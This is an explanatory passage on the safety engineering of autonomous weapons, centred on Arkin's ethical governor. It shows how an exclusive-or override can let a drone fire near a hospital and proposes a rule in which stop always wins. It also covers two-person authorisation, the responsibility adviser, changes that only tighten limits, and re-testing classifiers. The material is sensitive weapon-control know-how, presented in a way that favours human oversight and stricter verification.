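Even an approved weapon will sometimes be wrong, so Arkin's design lets an operator override the governor. Arkin, Wagner and Duncan, in *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, define the override with an exclusive or, written ⊕, which is true when exactly one of its two parts is true:

fire ⇔ (limits met) ⊕ (override)

The operator can use the same button to stop a shot that the governor permits or to allow one that it forbids. This is a problem because the button's effect depends on the governor's current decision, which can change while the button is on.

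Suppose an armed drone is about to make a lawful attack on an enemy convoy. The operator has doubts and presses override, so the drone holds fire. The convoy then parks beside a hospital. The governor now forbids the attack because it would be unlawful, but the override is still on, so exactly one of the two conditions is true and the drone may fire.

Arkin and colleagues require the operator to read and tick off an explanation of each violated constraint, and a second person to agree, before anyone overrides a prohibition. In the example, nobody gives a new order, so these safeguards are never triggered. The paper also describes the emergency stop as setting the permission to false directly, which would avoid the problem, but a system built from the published truth table as it stands would still have it.

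The remedy is to have two inputs, "stop" and "allow", and let "stop" always win:

fire ⇔ ¬stop ∧ (limits met ∨ allow)

Here ∨ means "or". The table follows the convoy under both rules, with "allow" off throughout.

| Moment | Limits met? | Override or stop | Exclusive-or rule | Separate inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convoy on an open road | yes | off | may fire | may fire |
| Operator intervenes | yes | on | holds fire | holds fire |
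| Convoy parks beside the hospital | no | on | may fire | holds fire |
| Operator releases the button | no | off | holds fire | holds fire |

With separate inputs, engineers can use a model checker to prove □(stop ⇒ ¬fire), which means that the weapon does not fire whenever stop is on. The exclusive-or rule fails this check, and the checker would print the hospital case or a similar one as a counterexample.

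The "allow" input also needs limits. If a commander allows one attack near an empty monument and the input lifts every prohibition, the weapon may also fire when a bus full of civilians pulls up. Each permission should therefore apply to one target, lift one prohibition and expire after a short time. Arkin and colleagues suggest that leaving out this kind of override may be wise, so that the system can err only by not firing. That seems right for the airfield gun, because two people would rarely have time to consider a forbidden shot before the drone arrived.

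### Two keys

Arkin and colleagues adapt their procedure for overriding a prohibition from a safety rule for unmanned systems. One person can trigger a stop, but for an override the weapon must receive two separate, validated messages in the right order from two authorised people or units. Neither message may originate on the weapon's own platform. The system then logs the override and reports it to military lawyers and international authorities.

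The same rule suits changes to the stored law of war, because deleting a prohibition has the same effect as overriding it and lasts longer. For the gun, an engineer could prepare the new record and sign it electronically. A lawyer would then check it against the treaty and sign the same version. The gun would reject a record with only one signature, or one altered after either person signed it.

Arkin and colleagues suggest that the operator and the operator's immediate superior both sign off on an override. But a junior operator may find it hard to refuse the person who writes their annual performance report, and two signatures add little if one signatory can't say no. For changes to the stored law, the second signature should come from someone outside that chain of command.

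### The responsibility adviser

Arkin's responsibility adviser, which briefs operators before a mission, works in five steps:

1. The operator enters a name, a military ID number and the date of the latest training, and the program checks them.
2. The operator chooses a mission from a list that a commander has approved.
3. The program shows each obligation in plain words, with related cases from the news, and the operator accepts them one at a time.
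4. It shows any prohibitions that have changed since the operator's training, which the operator also accepts.
5. The operator types his or her name to accept responsibility for the mission.

Arkin and colleagues tested this with an experimenter who played a new user in two scenarios, including the enemy funeral in a cemetery. The program displayed the right obligations and prohibitions. The group left it to later experiments to test whether operators make better decisions after reading them. Operators who click through the same screens every day may stop reading them.

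The adviser is partly a reply to the philosopher Robert Sparrow. He argues that using fully autonomous weapons is unethical because somebody must be responsible for a war crime, and that blaming the commander for what such a weapon did would be unjust. Arkin and colleagues answer that people, including those who write the rules of engagement and those who translate them into code, can explicitly accept responsibility at each stage.

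A typed name proves that somebody agreed, but people can fairly be held responsible only for what they could know and control. The tower operator can be held responsible for switching the gun on during a flying club's rally, but not for a wrong time stamp in the radar. An assurance case can help if each of its claims has a named owner.

Matthias, the critic of the governor, had identified a further gap in responsibility when a machine learns, because its operator can no longer predict what it will do. Arkin and colleagues reply that their ethical components don't use the kind of machine learning that people can't inspect. That answers Matthias about the constraints, but not about a trained classifier, which could still mistake a piloted microlight for a drone.

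### Changes that only tighten the limits

The one part of Arkin's ethical components that adapts is the adaptor, which raises its "guilt" value when an attack does more harm than the governor predicted. It may restrict the use of lethal force but never extend it. Once guilt passes a set maximum, it withdraws lethal force completely:

if V_guilt > Max_guilt, then P_l-ethical = ∅

Here ∅ is the empty set, so lethal responses are no longer permissible. The weapon can still move and observe. Arkin and colleagues want the constraints themselves changed only after the mission, and the adviser then explains the changes to the next operator.

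A change that only tightens the limits doesn't invalidate the earlier proof, because the weapon can do nothing that the proof did not already cover. Engineers can have a program check that a new rule is of this kind:

for every situation s, fire_new(s) ⇒ fire_old(s)

The check requires the new rule to permit fire only where the old one did. Widening the no-fire sector around the terminal from 10 degrees to 15 passes.

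Some changes that look stricter actually weaken a limit. Arkin's cultural-property prohibition, for example, covers only identified targets. If an engineer raises the certainty needed for identification from 0.9 to 0.95, a target with a certainty of 0.92 no longer counts as identified, so the prohibition doesn't protect it even if it is near a museum. A weapon with no separate rule against firing at unidentified targets could then attack it.

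Tightening can still leave the airfield undefended, so testers have to measure again how often the gun stops a drone.

### What to prove and test again

A weapon that needed senior officials' approval under Directive 3000.09 needs it again if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" from what the officials approved. Changes made after the first operational tests need testing to make sure that critical safety features still work. A change in how the weapon moves between operating states, for example from tracking to engaging, may require a new operational test of the whole system.

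The directive doesn't define "substantially". Twelve monthly updates that each alter 1% of the gun's decisions could together alter up to 12% of them, although no single update looks important. Reviewers should therefore compare each new version with the one that officials approved, not with last month's.

The work an update causes depends partly on where the limits are. The table applies to a system in which the governor comes after the coordination function and three behaviours can fire.

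| Change | With a governor | With behaviour-level limits |
|---|---|---|
| New aiming code in one behaviour | no new proof; repeat timing and firing tests | prove again that the behaviour can't bypass its limits; repeat the same tests |
| Longer distance in limit 3 | check one record and test both sides of the new boundary | do the same in all three behaviours |
| New coordination function | no new proof; test how well the gun performs | prove again that combined responses stay within the limits |
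| Retrained classifier | the proof stands; measure error rates and calibration again | the same |
| New radar or processor | check time stamps, delays and access to the trigger again | the same, for every behaviour that can fire |

A governor therefore avoids the need to repeat proofs after retraining, but a retrained classifier still needs most of its testing. If a single network does everything and a mask restricts its outputs, the proof of the mask still holds after retraining, but the network needs all its tests again.

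Repeating those tests for a classifier retrained every month would take about 36,000 trials a year, because each version needs 2,995 trials without a violation to support a violation rate below 1 in 1,000. A test range that runs ten trials a day would need about 300 days for each version.

An easier first step is to run the old and new classifiers on the same recordings. If they disagree about 40 of 3,000 real sightings, people can check all 40 to see whether the new version has begun to mistake microlights for drones. This comparison reveals new errors but not those that both versions make.

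AI tools may now write some of these updates. According to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*, guidance in force since 8 September 2026 treats AI-generated code as unverified, requires a human to review and approve AI-generated changes to safety-critical functions, and keeps developers accountable for the result. On the gun, the review requirement should cover the governor, the constraint records and everything that supplies their data.

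In a war, a commander may want an update overnight, for example because the enemy has started using a new decoy. A program can rerun the proofs and boundary tests within minutes and thousands of simulated encounters by morning, but range tests take longer. Until they are complete, the crew can keep the old version or run the new one with an operator selecting every target.
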